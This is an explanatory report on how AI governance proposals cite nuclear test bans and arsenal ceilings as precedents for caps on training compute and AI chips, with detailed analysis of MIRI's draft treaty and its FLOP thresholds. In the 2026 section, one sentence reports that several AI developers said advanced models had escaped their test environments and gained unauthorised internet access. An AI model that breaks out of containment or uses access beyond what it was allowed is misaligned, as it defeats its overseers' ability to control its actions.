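# How AI governance proposals use nuclear test bans and arsenal ceilings as precedents

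## What did test bans and arsenal ceilings limit, and what would AI compute limits restrict?

Nuclear arms control agreements restrict the testing, number and spread of nuclear weapons. Since about 2022, people who want to limit the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have pointed to some of these agreements as proof that rival governments can accept such limits and check on one another. The most relevant agreements here are test bans and arsenal ceilings. A test ban forbids nuclear explosions of some kind, in some place or above some size. An arsenal ceiling caps the number of missiles, bombers or warheads that a state may deploy (roughly, keep ready for use). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) also covers the nonproliferation treaties, which commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons.

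The proposed AI rules also come in two kinds. One would cap the size of a training run, the computation that produces an AI model. The other would limit the specialised chips that do the computing.

### The test bans

In March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Bikini atoll with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, almost double the prediction. The fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the people of a nearby atoll. Negotiations on ending tests began the next year and took eight years, mostly because of verification, or how to check that others keep an agreement. Tremors from an underground test can resemble those of an earthquake, and Western governments wanted on-site inspections to tell the two apart. According to the U.S. State Department's history of the talks, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the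 Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States insisted on at least seven.

Negotiators broke the deadlock by dropping underground tests from the ban. The foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October. The treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, 1964). It allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris leaves the territory of the state that conducts them. The ban includes explosions for peaceful purposes, because nobody could easily distinguish them from weapon tests without further controls.

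None of the treaty's five articles deals with verification. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva had proposed a control system with 170 to 180 posts on land, ten on ships, and aircraft flights, but the final text included no such system. According to the U.S. State Department history, this was because the ban covered only environments where both sides agreed that their existing detection systems could detect violations. The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

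Eleven years later, the United States and the Soviet Union added a limit on size. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. The text, available in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, bars each side from any underground weapon test with a yield above 150 kilotons, starting on 31 March 1976. That is the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, a hundredth of the yield of the Bikini explosion. Tests within the limit could continue, though each side promised to keep their number to a minimum, and a separate agreement was to govern peaceful underground explosions.

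Under the 1974 treaty, each party verifies compliance by national technical means, meaning its own satellites, sensors and other remote methods, and agrees not to interfere with the other party's monitoring. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty removed both the size threshold and the exempt environment. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. Article I, as printed in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), commits each party not to carry out any nuclear explosion, for weapons or any other purpose, and to prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The CTBTO is the Vienna organisation the treaty creates to oversee it, and for now a preparatory commission does its work.

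The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty covers verification in a long article and a protocol. Its International Monitoring System detects seismic waves in the ground, sound in the sea and very low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. The seismic part has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, by the Arms Control Association's count, and Baker puts the whole network at 300. The data go to a centre in Vienna that shares them with every party. A state that suspects a violation can demand clarification, which the other state must provide within 48 hours, or request an on-site inspection. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, 180 days after all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it. The treaty has not entered into force, according to the CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*.

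None of the three test ban treaties limits how many nuclear weapons a state may own. The preamble to the 1996 treaty describes its aim as constraining the development and improvement of weapons. A state could comply with Article I and still build more warheads of a design it had already tested.

### The arsenal ceilings

The first ceilings on long-range nuclear forces came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969. In May 1972 the talks produced a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, known as SALT I. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, meaning the silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the tubes that hold missiles on submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618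 for the Soviet Union, with up to 710 and 950 submarine tubes respectively. The agreement set no limit on bombers or warheads, so each side could mount several warheads on one missile.

Silos were a suitable unit to limit because they are large and fixed, and in Baker's account the two governments relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to verify their early agreements.

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, counted more things and counted them more finely. The text, in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, allows each side 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles (ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers) and 6,000 warheads. Within the 6,000 sit smaller ceilings, such as 4,900 for warheads on missiles of both kinds. Reductions came in steps:

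| Time after entry into force | Delivery vehicles | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| 5 years | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| 7 years | 1,600 | 6,000 |

The warhead figures refer to attributed warheads, which may differ from the number physically present. An accompanying memorandum assigned a fixed number of warheads to each existing type of missile. Under the basic rule for new types, a missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had flown with in a test. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, each of the first 180 Soviet ones as eight, and a bomber with other nuclear arms as one.

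The treaty also specified when an object began to count toward its limits. A missile silo counted once builders had finished digging it and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner. An ICBM counted when it first left the factory. Without such rules, the parties could have agreed on a limit of 1,600 and still disagreed about whether a given base complied. The collapse of the Soviet Union delayed entry into force until 1994, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates full implementation to 2001. START I expired in December 2009.

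Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its successor, New START, in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's chronology. Article II, as given in *New START Treaty* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, sets three ceilings for each side: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The parties had seven years to meet these limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) explains that the treaty was to last ten years, with an extension of at most five, so it could not run past February 2026.

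A U.S. government fact sheet, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, calls the warhead ceiling 74% lower than that of START I, but the two ceilings are only loosely comparable because the counting rules changed. New START counts the warheads actually on deployed missiles, and it counts every nuclear bomber as one warhead, including bombers that START I would have counted as ten. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty does not count warheads off their launchers, and it allows monitoring of spare missiles but does not cap them. To verify compliance, the parties exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes, and inspected each other's bases, in addition to using satellites.

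Some AI governance proposals also cite a much older ceiling, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the naval armament of the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks). The draft's annotation cites a table in the naval treaty that lists by name the ships the parties had to scrap.

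### Compute, training runs and chips

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. The standard measure is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24 FLOP, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. The total FLOP used in a training run is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

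Current AI models consist largely of parameters, numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or changes these parameters. In MIRI's draft, the term covers both pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from very large datasets, and the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that adapt it to particular tasks. Using a finished model to answer a question, called inference, also takes compute, but it isn't training because it doesn't change the parameters.

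Most of this work happens on AI chips, processors built mainly for such calculations. Chips differ in computing power, so proposals often convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a processor from the American company NVIDIA. MIRI assumes that one H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second in half precision, a number format that stores each value in 16 bits. Precision also affects the FLOP count, since a developer could do the same job with fewer operations at higher precision or more at lower precision. The draft therefore counts either the half-precision equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. START I's rules for bombers were a similar counting convention.

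A training cap forbids any single training run above a stated number of FLOP. A chip limit restricts how many AI chips a state or site may hold, or where and how it may hold them. A limit on where and how chips are held does not need a national total. For example, MIRI's article on chips would require every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a facility that its government has declared to an international agency and opened to inspection.

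The most FLOP a group of chips can perform is the number of chips times the speed of each times the seconds they run. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at full rated speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the training cap in MIRI's draft. A thousand would need less than twelve days. Real chips fall short of their rated speed for much of a run, so actual training would take longer.

### Events and inventories

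Test bans and training caps both apply to events, so they have to specify which events count. Arsenal ceilings and chip limits apply to stocks of objects, which still exist after an inspector has counted them. The table compares the four rules.

| Rule | What it limits | Unit of measure | How parties checked, or would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Event: a nuclear explosion | Kilotons of yield (1974); the 1963 and 1996 treaties count any explosion they cover | Satellites and remote sensors; on-site inspections under the 1996 treaty once in force |
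| Training cap | Event: a training run | FLOP | Reports to an agency before larger permitted runs; monitoring of the run |
| Arsenal ceiling | Inventory: missiles, bombers, warheads | Launchers (SALT I); delivery vehicles and warheads (START I, New START) | Satellites; from START I, also declarations and inspections |
| Chip limit | Inventory: AI chips | H100-equivalents | Declared sites, inventories and inspections |

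The "would check" entries come from MIRI's draft, but other designs exist. Baker, for instance, focuses on mechanisms built into the chips, which could give evidence about the training done on them.

Among the test bans, the 1974 treaty is the most similar in form to a training cap. It allowed explosions up to a set yield and banned larger ones, whereas the 1963 treaty restricted tests by location and the 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. A nuclear explosion is over almost at once, but a large training run lasts days or months. MIRI's draft would let its agency request copies of the model during training and order a pause if the copies showed worrying abilities.

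Limits on events and limits on inventories overlap more in practice than in the table. START I set a ceiling, but the number of warheads it attributed to a new missile depended on flight tests, which are events, and each side tracked the other's tests by radar. Chips and training runs overlap in a similar way. A state's stock of chips determines the largest run it can finish in a given time, so a strict enough limit on chips would restrict the size of runs even without a training cap. It would also restrict inference, which uses the same chips.

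## Who has drawn on nuclear precedents for AI, and how often is it a test ban or a ceiling?

People who write about AI governance often cite nuclear history, but they seldom cite test bans or arsenal ceilings. They more often cite the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons renounce them, or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that those states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Both serve to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. The ceilings and the early test bans mainly restrained countries that already had the weapons, and the United States and China are closer to that position in AI.

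### A review of 43 works

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) systematically reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers. Her search strings paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA", "atoms for peace" and "nonproliferation". She then scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the works she chose.

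Hatz included a work if its main purpose was to offer insight into AI risks or governance and it drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defines broadly enough to include deterrence theory and Cold War arms races. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, works that made no recommendation for AI, and proposals to extend existing treaties or law to particular AI uses, such as autonomous weapons.

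Hatz sorts the 43 works by the governance problem they address. Those on the early development of powerful technologies draw on the 1930s and 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research secret and the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. Those on security and strategy adapt ideas such as mutual assured destruction, or rework President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme as "Chips for Peace". Others consider which international institutions and agreements AI governance could imitate. The newest group, on domestic safety regulation, draws on reactor regulators and nuclear liability law.

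Treaties between nuclear powers come up mainly in the group on institutions and agreements. Hatz gives no totals by precedent, but the works she cites for each are easy to count.

| Precedent | Works Hatz cites for it | Of these, 2022 or later | What the works use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 10 | 8 | Model for an AI agency that sets standards and monitors compliance |
| NPT | 3 | 3 | Lessons on when states accept a bargain; a scheme of limited spread and shared benefits |
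| Arms treaties (START, the missile treaty known as INF, the chemical and biological weapons conventions) | 5 | 3 | Possible agreements on military AI |
| Test bans | 0 | 0 | None |

Klein and Patrick's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment appears in both of the first two rows, so the IAEA and the NPT together account for twelve works. START is the only ceiling in the third row. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles, and the two conventions are not about nuclear weapons. Hatz mentions START once, in a list, without saying which of the five works use it.

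The count of zero for test bans covers only what Hatz's chapter mentions, not everything in the 43 works. Baker's study, one of the 43, describes the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Hatz cites it for a general argument about verification, so the treaty does not appear in her chapter. Her search terms may also bias the sample, since the ones she lists include the IAEA by name but no individual treaty. Her text dates from August 2025, too early to cover much of that year's treaty drafting, and her bibliography omits a 2023 draft treaty on a compute cap. Even so, the gap of twelve to five, with one ceiling among the five, is too wide for these flaws to explain.

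In the review, works on arms treaties mostly concern military AI, while scholars who want governments to control chips usually compare them with fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that chips suit similar controls because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, but conceded that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. The comparison with fissile material favours the NPT and its inspectors as a precedent over START and the other ceilings.

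### From 2022 to 2025

Work on military AI did give ceilings serious attention at the start of the period. In October 2022 Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth published *AI and Arms Control* through the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They collected attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern agreements and looked for what separated the successes from the failures. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) set out the argument in a journal article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

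They divide the question into desirability and feasibility. States want to control a weapon when its horror or destabilising effect outweighs its military value. They can control it when the rule is clear, each side can comply and verify that others do, and few countries need to agree. Comparing nuclear with chemical weapons, they conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, which is discouraging for anyone who thinks AI will be decisive in war.

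New START is Lamberth and Scharre's example of an arms limitation treaty, their term for a ceiling, and the NPT is their example of a treaty that blocks access to the underlying technology. They find that complete bans hold up better in wartime than rules with exceptions. Ceilings depart somewhat from this pattern, since Washington and Moscow reached a series of agreements with complicated rules, including SALT I, START and New START. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to two advantages: only two governments had to agree, and the treaties limited what each side built in peacetime, not how it fought a war.

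Lamberth and Scharre are cautious about AI. They compare it to electricity, doubt that any nonproliferation regime could "bottle up" the technology, and think that many countries and companies would have to join an agreement. But they list restrictions on computing hardware among the ways states might verify a limit on military AI. They treat hardware as a means of enforcing limits on weapons, whereas later proposals for compute caps would limit the hardware itself.

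In 2023 public debate moved to the IAEA. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, called for a similar international body to oversee superintelligence. Objections soon followed, and in June Afina and Lewis (2023) complained in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, that the parallel with nuclear weapons was "distorting the conversation about regulation". Scholars still kept writing about the IAEA model, and eight of the ten works in the IAEA row above date from 2023 or 2024. Such an agency could inspect and report on compliance with compute limits, but somebody would still have to agree on the limits. In the nuclear case, a separate set of treaties did that.

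That November, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), one of the first attempts to write such a treaty for AI. Their draft would place a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. They took principles from the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and another AI treaty proposal from 2023. A compute cap is closer in form to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, but the models they acknowledged were a nonproliferation treaty and a treaty that abolishes a class of weapon.

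*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), presents the decline of test bans and ceilings as an effect of a wider geopolitical breakdown. It lists the American exit from the INF Treaty in 2019, Russia's suspension of New START and Russia's retreat from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. FIIA still sees a useful precedent in Cold War arms reductions, which rivals agreed to because stability and reciprocity served both of them. It thinks a similar logic could remove some of the unsafe elements of the AI race. It also credits expert communities with supplying the knowledge behind safeguards against nuclear proliferation, and wants AI specialists to play the same role.

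By 2025, proposals were being drafted in much more detail. MIRI attached a discussion of precedents to each article of its draft treaty, linking past agreements to particular clauses instead of to the proposal as a whole. Test bans and ceilings serve as precedents for specific provisions mostly in documents of this kind.

### The arms control community and the press in 2026

On 10 February 2026, days after New START expired, the Federation of American Scientists brought more than 60 people from government, industry, think tanks, universities and philanthropy to Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, co-hosted and paid for the event. Although the timing made arsenal ceilings a likely topic, the Federation's published account, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), mentions New START only to say that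 its expiry had left the world in unknown territory. It treats nuclear tests as historical events and as a source of data for weapon designers, never as something a treaty forbids.

The participants focused on the nonproliferation model and mostly doubted it. They thought the IAEA might be a poor guide for AI, because private companies build AI, whereas governments built the bomb. They also doubted that anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the nonproliferation regime, and leaned towards smaller steps: voluntary commitments, exchanges between experts, and agreed limits on especially dangerous uses.

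Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote one of the two essays that participants received beforehand. He mentions treaty proposals for capping compute, citing Miotti's in a footnote, and compares them with the NPT. He describes the NPT as a three-part bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to pursue them, those states get access to peaceful nuclear technology and accept verification, and the nuclear-armed states promise to work towards disarmament. Panda thinks it would be hard to find equivalent terms for AI that satisfy the countries that have advanced systems, those close to having them and everyone else. He mentions arms control between nuclear-armed states in a single sentence, where he says it has helped.

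Panda also disputes the comparison that Hatz found behind many compute proposals, arguing that "fissile material is not compute". The physics of a bomb lets the IAEA define, mostly in advance, how much enriched uranium or plutonium is a "significant quantity". Nobody can define a comparable amount of compute as neatly, because data, training methods and system design also determine how dangerous a model is. His objection applies to any numerical limit on compute, whichever treaty its supporters cite, since they would still have to justify the number.

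Three nonproliferation scholars, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), published *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* in the July/August issue of *Arms Control Today*, the magazine of the Arms Control Association. They begin with companies rather than a treaty, writing that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations, and that a decision to release a model can change the risk from weapons of mass destruction. By "anticipatory" they mean that governments, firms and security experts should shape the technology together before early choices become hard to change.

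Opponents of an AI treaty also cite arms control history. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They treat arms control with the Soviet Union, and the Treaty of Versailles before it, as precedents against such an agreement. Either side can therefore cite the superpower treaties, depending on whether a writer looks at the signatures or at what the parties did afterwards.

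That summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that advanced models had escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The nuclear comparisons that followed in the press were again mostly with the IAEA. In September a *Foreign Affairs* article, published in Russian by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika (2026), noted that Altman often refers to the agency when asked how to regulate AI, and that CIA director John Ratcliffe had drawn the same analogy. The article presents nuclear governance as a source of inspiration but not a ready-made template, partly because historians still dispute successes that admirers attribute to it. It also describes the summer's incidents as unlikely to create lasting political pressure, since they did no large-scale damage and most people have no experience of anything like them.

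The clearest use of a test ban that year was *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), published in August on the security site War on the Rocks by Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University. It imagines an agreement under which neither the United States nor China may carry out a training run above a set amount of compute without declaring it and submitting to monitoring. Daley compares this with the 1963 dispute over how many inspections a comprehensive test ban needed. Each side's figure was a political judgement about how much uncertainty its government could accept, not a seismologist's calculation. He expects the same dispute over how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect.

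Daley finds one encouraging precedent in the later test ban. Its Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators then built into the 1996 treaty's verification system, which is evidence that technical work can start before governments agree on terms. But he thinks AI cannot wait that long. He treats the 1963 episode mainly as a warning, and the agreement he has in mind would allow large training runs once they are declared, so he is not citing a test ban in support of a training cap.

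Other writers looked beyond nuclear weapons. Tech Policy Press's *The world has arms control regimes* (2026) points to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states and legal verification powers, while AI companies are hiring their own staff to do similar work without answering to any treaty body. On 2 September, Uppsala University (2026) published findings on arms control agreements in general from its Alva Myrdal Centre, where Hatz also works. The largest category, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight at all. Those who cite START or the IAEA are therefore choosing from the better-supervised part of the record. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which has no verification article, would presumably rank much lower for oversight.

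### Evidence, template and rhetoric

Apart from the warnings that Daley and Dodge and Hochberg draw, these citations serve three purposes, and a precedent that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

The least demanding use of a precedent is to show that a limit is possible at all. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk on a treaty proposal, the researcher Aaron Scher listed the NPT, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He was answering people who think regulating AI development is "totally crazy", and said that similar things "have been done before to some extent". He also asked his audience not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal or that everyone knows how to write one. An arsenal ceiling would have served his purpose as well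 as the NPT, and perhaps better, since SALT and START bound two hostile superpowers. Either precedent refutes the claim that rival governments never accept limits on important technologies, but leaves open whether they would accept one on AI chips.

The details of a precedent start to matter when a proposal copies a treaty's mechanisms. Miotti and Wasil did this with the principles of the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and MIRI modelled the annexes to its draft on the inspection and accounting rules under the NPT. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, is a looser example. It recommends verification mechanisms like those in SALT, and suggests that trust-building for AI might involve shared technical standards, shared code repositories or third-party audits. SALT is a ceiling, but *Cold War to Code War* takes no number from it, and its suggestions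 look little like SALT, which relied on each side's own satellites for verification. START's rules on when a missile begins to count would be more useful text to copy for a chip inventory.

Rhetorical uses invoke the seriousness of nuclear weapons or the reputation of efforts to control them, but use none of the terms of those efforts. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared himself to Szilard. Miotti came closer to citing an agreement in a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion, which proposed an international ban on superintelligence under a "trust but verify" regime, "similar to how we have handled nuclear deterrence". The slogan belongs to arms control, which limits weapons and checks the limits, while deterrence works through the threat of retaliation.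 He then answered doubts about cooperation with China by saying that people once doubted nuclear nonproliferation too, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The second point concerns use, whereas nonproliferation concerns how many states have the bomb, and several acquired it after 1945.

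## Why are caps on training runs compared with test bans?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest version of MIRI's draft treaty, and it is unusually explicit in comparing a training cap to a test ban. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Article IV caps training runs.

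### What Article IV would do

Under Article IV, each government would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, including its own and those of companies or anyone else in its jurisdiction.

The draft sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for post-training, which it defines as any training after a model's pre-training, or further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the parameters of many of these models, so no government can stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications.

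Under the treaty, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission. Before a run starts, the government has to give the treaty's technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and from China must both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can then monitor the run and order a pause.

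Nobody has to report a training run below 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach that figure, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to pass it by accident.

The technical body can authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its director-general considers safe. The director-general can also change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto.

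An earlier text, *Article IV*, was more permissive. It appeared on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. A run could go ahead if the agency did not reply to a report within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. Exceptions needed a two-thirds vote of the council. The November version instead requires written consent from both rivals, so a run that nobody has approved is now forbidden.

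Only Article IV's upper limit on training runs closely resembles the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. That treaty banned weapon tests above 150 kilotons, but neither superpower needed the other's permission for smaller ones. Article IV would require permission even for a run one-hundredth the size of the largest it allows.

### The 150-kiloton precedent

In a note on precedents for Article IV of their draft, Scher and colleagues write that numerical caps are common in international agreements because a number prevents disputes over how to interpret words. Their first example is the 1974 cap of 150 kilotons on nuclear tests. They write that its purpose and effect was to hinder, "at least somewhat", the development of larger and more destructive "city buster" warheads. Training runs are similar in that, as of mid-2025, developers needed larger ones to make more general and capable models,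 which Scher and colleagues regard as more hazardous.

They mention the 1963 treaty only in a footnote. For a cap below what states already have, they cite START I and the Washington Naval Treaty, which required their parties to give up existing weapons. They could have used the 1974 treaty here too, since its limit was far below the yield of the 1954 Bikini explosion.

Scher and colleagues also claim that the training cap reduces the risk of a developer accidentally and irreversibly crossing a dangerous capability level, a benefit they call "non-parallel". Nuclear tests could surprise their designers too, and the Bikini device released far more energy than predicted. Its fallout did lasting harm, but the test destroyed the device, whereas a training run leaves a model that people can copy.

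Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the draft, points out in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 processors to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The parameters of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a state deleted every copy of a dangerous model, it might be unable to prove this to its rivals. One breach of the training cap could therefore permanently damage the agreement, whereas the 1974 treaty could have survived one oversized explosion.

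A training cap is a stronger kind of rule than a nuclear test ban. A nuclear test gives a state information about a weapon, which it can still build without testing. A training run produces the model itself, so a government that never carries out the run will not have the model unless it steals or copies someone else's. In this respect a training cap resembles a ban on manufacturing as much as a ban on testing.

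Scher and colleagues do not set out their comparison as a formal argument, but it seems to need three premises:

1. A quantity that people can measure stands in for the danger. For warheads this is yield, and for AI models it is training FLOP.
2. The quantity belongs to a discrete event, which a state must go through to get the dangerous thing.
3. A number settles whether somebody broke the rule, so the parties do not have to argue about wording.

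If all three premises hold, then forbidding events above the number limits the danger. Barnett argues that a training threshold can work only if advanced models require large, monitored groups of chips and the models developers can train below the threshold stay harmless. These conditions mostly bear on the first two premises, where the comparison is weakest.

### FLOP as a stand-in for danger

A warhead's yield directly measures its destructive energy, but a model's danger has to be inferred from the computation used to train it, measured in FLOP. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training. They call computational resources "an available proxy".

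Training compute has decent support as a proxy for a model's capability. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make fewer errors when predicting data. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable.

The second link is looser than the first. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers dispute such jumps and attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring, but the article argues that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones people care about, because a sum is either right or wrong. A regulator can therefore expect a larger run to produce a better model, but cannot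 predict from its size which abilities will appear. The arithmetic jump came at only twice the level where Article IV begins to require permission.

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below the largest existing runs. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because they expect training at that level to be safe with current algorithms, and partly to leave a buffer. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also mentions the strong abilities of current models. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) gives a much higher example cap of 10^27 FLOP, with a separate limit on how fast a model may run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and adds requirements for it rather than banning it. The table compares these thresholds with some actual runs,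 using Scher and colleagues' figures for individual models.

| Run or rule | FLOP | Multiple of MIRI's cap |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's cap | 10^24 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese, open) | 3×10^24 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Chinese, open) | about 4×10^24 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, open) | about 5×10^24 | 5 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 10 |
| Largest runs of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimates | about 5×10^26 | 500 |
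| Aguirre's example cap | 10^27 | 1,000 |

Scher and colleagues describe many near-frontier models as only slightly above their cap. That is accurate for the three in the table but not for the very largest runs, which have probably grown since 2025. The cap would prevent developers from repeating, let alone exceeding, the runs behind today's leading models.

The larger problem is that developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability, because algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three a year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Barnett gives estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

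If the FLOP needed for a given ability fall by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at a fixed cap *C* matches a run of *C*×*g*^*t* FLOP at the start. At a factor of three, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 3×10^24 after a year and about 8×10^25 after four. It would catch up with the largest runs of 2025 in between five and six years. At a factor of 60, this would take about eighteen months. To hold ability constant, the coalition would have to lower the cap by the same factor every year. The cap would reach 10^22 FLOP, the size that needs no permission today, in a little over four years at the slow rate and a little over one at the fast rate.

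These projections are rough, since nobody knows whether such gains apply equally to small and large runs, or how long they can continue. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. They worry about such jumps because there could be little warning.

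Unlike a cap on training runs, a limit on the yield of nuclear tests keeps its meaning as technology improves. A designer may learn to get 150 kilotons from a lighter warhead, but the explosion is still 150 kilotons, so the negotiators of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not have to schedule reductions in their limit.

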